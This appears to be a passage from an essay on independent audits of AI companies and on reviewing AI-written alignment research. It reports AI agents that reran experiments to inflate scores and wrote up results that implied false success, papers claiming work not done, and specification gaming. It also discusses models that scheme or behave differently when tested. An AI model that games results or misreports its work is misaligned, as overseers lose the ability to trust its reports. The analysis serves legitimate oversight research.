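Under the three tests of independence in IEEE 1012, these evaluators have technical independence because they did not build the models, but their managerial independence is incomplete because the companies control access and redactions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies.

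Outside evaluators vary in their financial independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and METR took none for its recent work at Anthropic. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledges pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

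### What redaction does to an audit

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much the right to redact can matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

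METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. For this study, the company could redact any non-public information, a broader right than redacting only the set categories it announced in October. An earlier METR pilot with four companies went better. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies withheld almost nothing else that mattered to its conclusions.

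A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the full report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the missing material could help other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

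Byrne's request suggests a reasonable compromise, in which a company keeps trade secrets out of print but still shows the evidence to an independent body. Transluce's arrangement only partly does this, because the committee that will see everything is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and so belongs to the organisation under review. The right to disclose that a redaction affected the conclusions is also valuable, because without it METR's readers would not know how much was missing.

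In September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may have to agree the scope of their work before they know which standards they will be auditing against.

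### What auditors should ask for

An auditor of human review should start with the workload. The company should provide the number of outputs, the hours of qualified reviewer time, and how long a proper review takes. The auditor should measure the length of a review by watching a few thorough ones instead of relying on timesheets.

Detection rates for each important type of defect come next, with the number of tests used to measure each rate. The auditor can check these rates by planting errors without telling the review team's managers.

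Records of overrides show what happened when reviewers disagreed with the AI. The auditor should read some of these records to check whether the reviewer or the AI was right, look for objections that reviewers later withdrew, and interview those reviewers without their managers present. A survey at Boeing revealed pressure that signed certificates would not have shown.

Finally, the auditor should find out who can stop a release and whether anyone has done so. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence a company's decisions, and the same is true of reviewers' objections. If reviewers objected to 20 releases in a year and all 20 went ahead unchanged, they have no authority in practice, even if the policy grants it. If they never objected, the auditor can arrange a drill with a planted defect serious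 enough to require a stop, and record whether the release halts, how long that takes and who tries to overrule the reviewer.

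## Reviewing research done by AI, where no clear standard exists

An auditor can plant a wrong dose in a program because a pharmacist knows the right one, but nobody yet knows the right answer to an open research question. A reviewer of AI-written research has to judge whether the experiments were suitable and whether the conclusion follows from them, and experts often disagree about both.

Mistakes could do the most harm in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. One leading proposal is to let AI agents do more and more of this work, including the studies meant to show that the next, more capable model is safe. If reviewers approve a safety study that is wrong, a company could release a dangerous model.

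### When experts' judgement is unreliable

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks have none. People may still judge the results of fuzzy tasks well. For example, almost anyone can recognise a bus in a picture, though few could define what makes a picture show one. The paper mainly focuses on fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

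Many physicists in the 19th century, for example, believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. A second or third physicist asked to review a paper on the aether would probably have shared the belief.

Experiments and a new theory eventually corrected the physicists. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct their mistakes this way, because the decisive experiment would be to give a powerful model the opportunity to do serious harm and see what it does.

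### How errors could survive review

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI agents are not trying to sabotage the research. The agents study the next model, and people or agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Nobody can measure scheming directly, so the studies use substitutes such as honesty tests. The paper gives several reasons why errors in this work would be harder to find than errors in human research.

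Developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a body of AI-written research contains 500 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 500 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They catch 550 errors and miss 450. If training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, 50 obvious and 400 subtle errors remain. At the same detection rates, reviewers now catch 125 and miss 325. The number caught has fallen by 77% but the number missed by only 28%, so the drop in errors caught greatly overstates the improvement.

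Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this for a common method that trains models to produce answers people rate highly. After training, human evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. The share of answers they judged wrongly rose from 42.9% to 58.5% in one question-answering test and from 31.3% to 45.7% in programming. This evidence comes from models that are now old and from tasks much simpler than a research project.

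AI errors may also differ from human ones. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Bowkis and colleagues support this point with examples and argument, but do not measure how often reviewers miss such errors.

Many AI-written studies may also share the same flaws, because the agents have the same training. There is some evidence that agents think alike. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment for Anthropic in which agents proposed 1,601 training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach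 from one earlier paper. But the agents read the same literature survey and saw one another's results, which probably explains part of the similarity. The experiment also did not measure whether the methods shared flaws, as AI-written programs often do.

Even if every study is correct, people can combine them into an overconfident conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming. To put numbers on this, suppose the chance of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers. Each study would look reassuring 90% of the time if the model were safe and 50% of the time if it were scheming. If the ten studies are independent and all look reassuring, the chance of scheming falls to 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400.

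Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case a scheming model would look as good as a safe one, the chance of scheming after ten reassuring studies is 2.5%. A hundred more studies with the same assumption would barely lower that chance.

The mathematics is sound, but the 10% figure is invented, and in practice researchers may not know which assumptions their studies share. They could base the assessment on a few key studies to make the connections easier to see, but if an agent chooses those studies, the researchers have to trust its choice.

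Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to produce more research than people can check carefully, as already happens at academic conferences. They predict that future systems will use arguments that people cannot follow.

### How AI-written studies have fared

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers by human researchers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and extra computing power for experiments. Those researchers then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as they would a submission to a leading conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

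The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. But their judgement was poor. The agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. One agent tried a few possible signals, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal existed.

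The agents could also ask an AI reviewer for comments. It rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it mixed serious objections with many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both papers were poor, so the test does not show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

This evidence is limited because it covers only two questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. However, the researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same weaknesses. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, and a company will rarely have reviewers that well prepared for a question nobody has studied before.

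In a test by the research group Epoch AI, the agents' papers were misleading as well as weak. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement, but both write-ups implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by luck, and their own records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

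Repeating a run and reporting only the best score can make a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly and follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A reviewer cannot detect this from the best score alone, but can from a complete log of the runs.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried to create a standard in advance. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, helped choose 15 follow-up studies to earlier papers and set conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI models received these conditions and wrote 135 papers, which an AI judge checked. No paper met every condition, and 114 failed the checks for honesty. The judge found that 90 papers did not match their code and 68 claimed work the AI had not completed.

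A single failed check was enough to fail a paper. Newer models did much better than older ones, with GPT-6 Astra passing the honesty checks on 11 of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 4.8 on none. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and when Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a different AI model judge 30 of the papers, that model passed twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra had. The pass rate therefore depends heavily on the judge, even when the conditions for passing are written down.

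Anyone who has supervised students would recognise the skipped experiments, wrong numbers and exaggerated conclusions, so these studies give little support to the idea that AI errors look different from human ones. However, the studies include only the errors that someone found, and unfamiliar ones may have gone unnoticed.

### When a benchmark can judge the result

The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment did much better, and they had clear measures of success. They tried to correct faults in small AI models, such as sycophancy or helping with harmful requests. They could see their scores on several benchmarks, but the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The best methods worked on larger models too. In separate audits, another AI tried to provoke the fault in conversation, and the improved models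 did better in almost all of them.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This resembles the plan Bowkis and colleagues worry about, in which one model helps align the next. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But those researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly repeated runs in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 was among the reported best methods.

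Even this careful set-up may have missed a problem. The researchers rejected a method if a test clearly showed that it had reduced the model's general abilities. On the test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was small enough to be due to chance, so every method passed. Ten falls out of ten are much harder to dismiss, because if rises and falls were equally likely and the tests were independent, this would happen only about once in a thousand times. Some of the tests shared a starting model, so they were not fully independent, but a reviewer should still look at such results together as well as individually.

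Benchmark results also need expert checking. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable beat the human speed record for training an image classifier by 7.6%. Fable also exploited gaps in the rules, and people had to regrade much of its work to separate the real gain from the false one.

Another version of the Anthropic paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). It warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. For example, there is no benchmark for a fault that nobody has noticed.

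### Carlsmith's more hopeful view

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith suggests that AI could use the kinds of research people can judge to improve how people judge the rest. The essay divides research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they only need to check whether a number improves. In what the essay calls normal science, they can use experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue.

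Much alignment research is normal science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Carlsmith would automate this part first and then have AI run many experiments on ways to evaluate conceptual work. For example, physicists who do not know string theory could try to judge new results in it with help from AI systems that argue opposite sides. Researchers who know which results are correct could measure how often the physicists judge them correctly.

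Researchers could also use seeded errors to test reasoning. They would plant mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether those people catch them with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise where one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help.

AI help of this kind is still unreliable. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of nearly identical experiment plans, with a flaw planted in one plan of each pair. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% at picking the sounder plan. The models tended to prefer flawed plans that looked more specific, transparent or conventional, qualities that might also impress a hurried human reviewer.

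Carlsmith would examine how an AI system behaves as well as what it produces. If a model trained on easy problems does well on harder ones that people can still check, this is some evidence that it will do well on problems they cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm this for the hardest tasks, because people cannot judge the model's work on them.

Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the evidence, and that a company may not get a second chance after a serious mistake. The main dispute is therefore over whether practice on questions with known answers can prepare people and AI systems for questions without them. For faults that benchmarks can measure, Chen and colleagues' results support the first stage of the plan. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were still poor at normal science, though models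 have improved since. None of these experiments tests the second stage, in which automated research would make conceptual work easier to judge.

### Reviewing one safety study

An invented example shows how far a reviewer can get today. A company asks an AI agent to test a training method that should make its next model more honest. The agent's paper makes three claims:

1. In 500 test conversations, the model lied in 60 without the method and in 10 with it.
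2. The model has become more honest in general, not just better at this test.
3. The model is safe to use without supervision.

An engineer can check the first claim by tracing the numbers and repeating the experiment. The 10 appears in the agent's logs, but it is the figure for a smaller model. The model in question lied in 20 conversations.

When AI agents write papers, they can report a number that is in their files but comes from the wrong experiment, measure or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 of the papers that agents had written for Lee and colleagues. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. Searching the files for a number would have accepted at least 87% of these misattributed numbers.

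A program that also compared the surrounding text did better, and people confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it approved. But it approved only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the others had proper support too. A person therefore has to check the numbers that such a program cannot confirm.

The engineer then notices that the agent trained the model eight times and reported the best run. Three new runs produce 26, 29 and 32 lies, an average of 29. The method still seems to halve the number of lies, a useful reduction but a much smaller one than the paper claimed.

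The second claim needs an expert because it depends on what counts as honest. An AI grader had accepted any answer that contained no false statement. The expert thinks a true answer can still mislead by leaving something out, so they read 100 answers the grader had accepted from each version of the model and find 5 misleading ones in each sample. Scaled up to all 500 conversations, this gives about 82 dishonest answers without the method and 53 with it, a reduction of about a third, compared with five-sixths in the agent's paper.

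At three minutes per answer, this reading takes ten hours, and the result is still rough. If 5 of 100 answers are found to be misleading, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If another expert rejects the broader definition of honesty, the two should record their disagreement, because averaging their verdicts would hide that the conclusion depends on the definition. The reviewers should also check whether file names or the wording of the conversations could have indicated to the model that it was in a test.

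No available check settles the third claim. A model that can detect a test might behave well in it and differently elsewhere, and the company cannot safely give it the power to do serious harm to find out. More tests help, but even 10,000 without a harmful act could not rule out a rate of 300 such acts per million tasks. That figure holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is again a matter of judgement.

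The reviewers can therefore approve the first claim with corrected numbers, report the second as a disputed judgement and strike out the third. The company might still use the model, but it would need safeguards that work even if the model is dishonest, such as giving it only tasks whose results people can check or undo.
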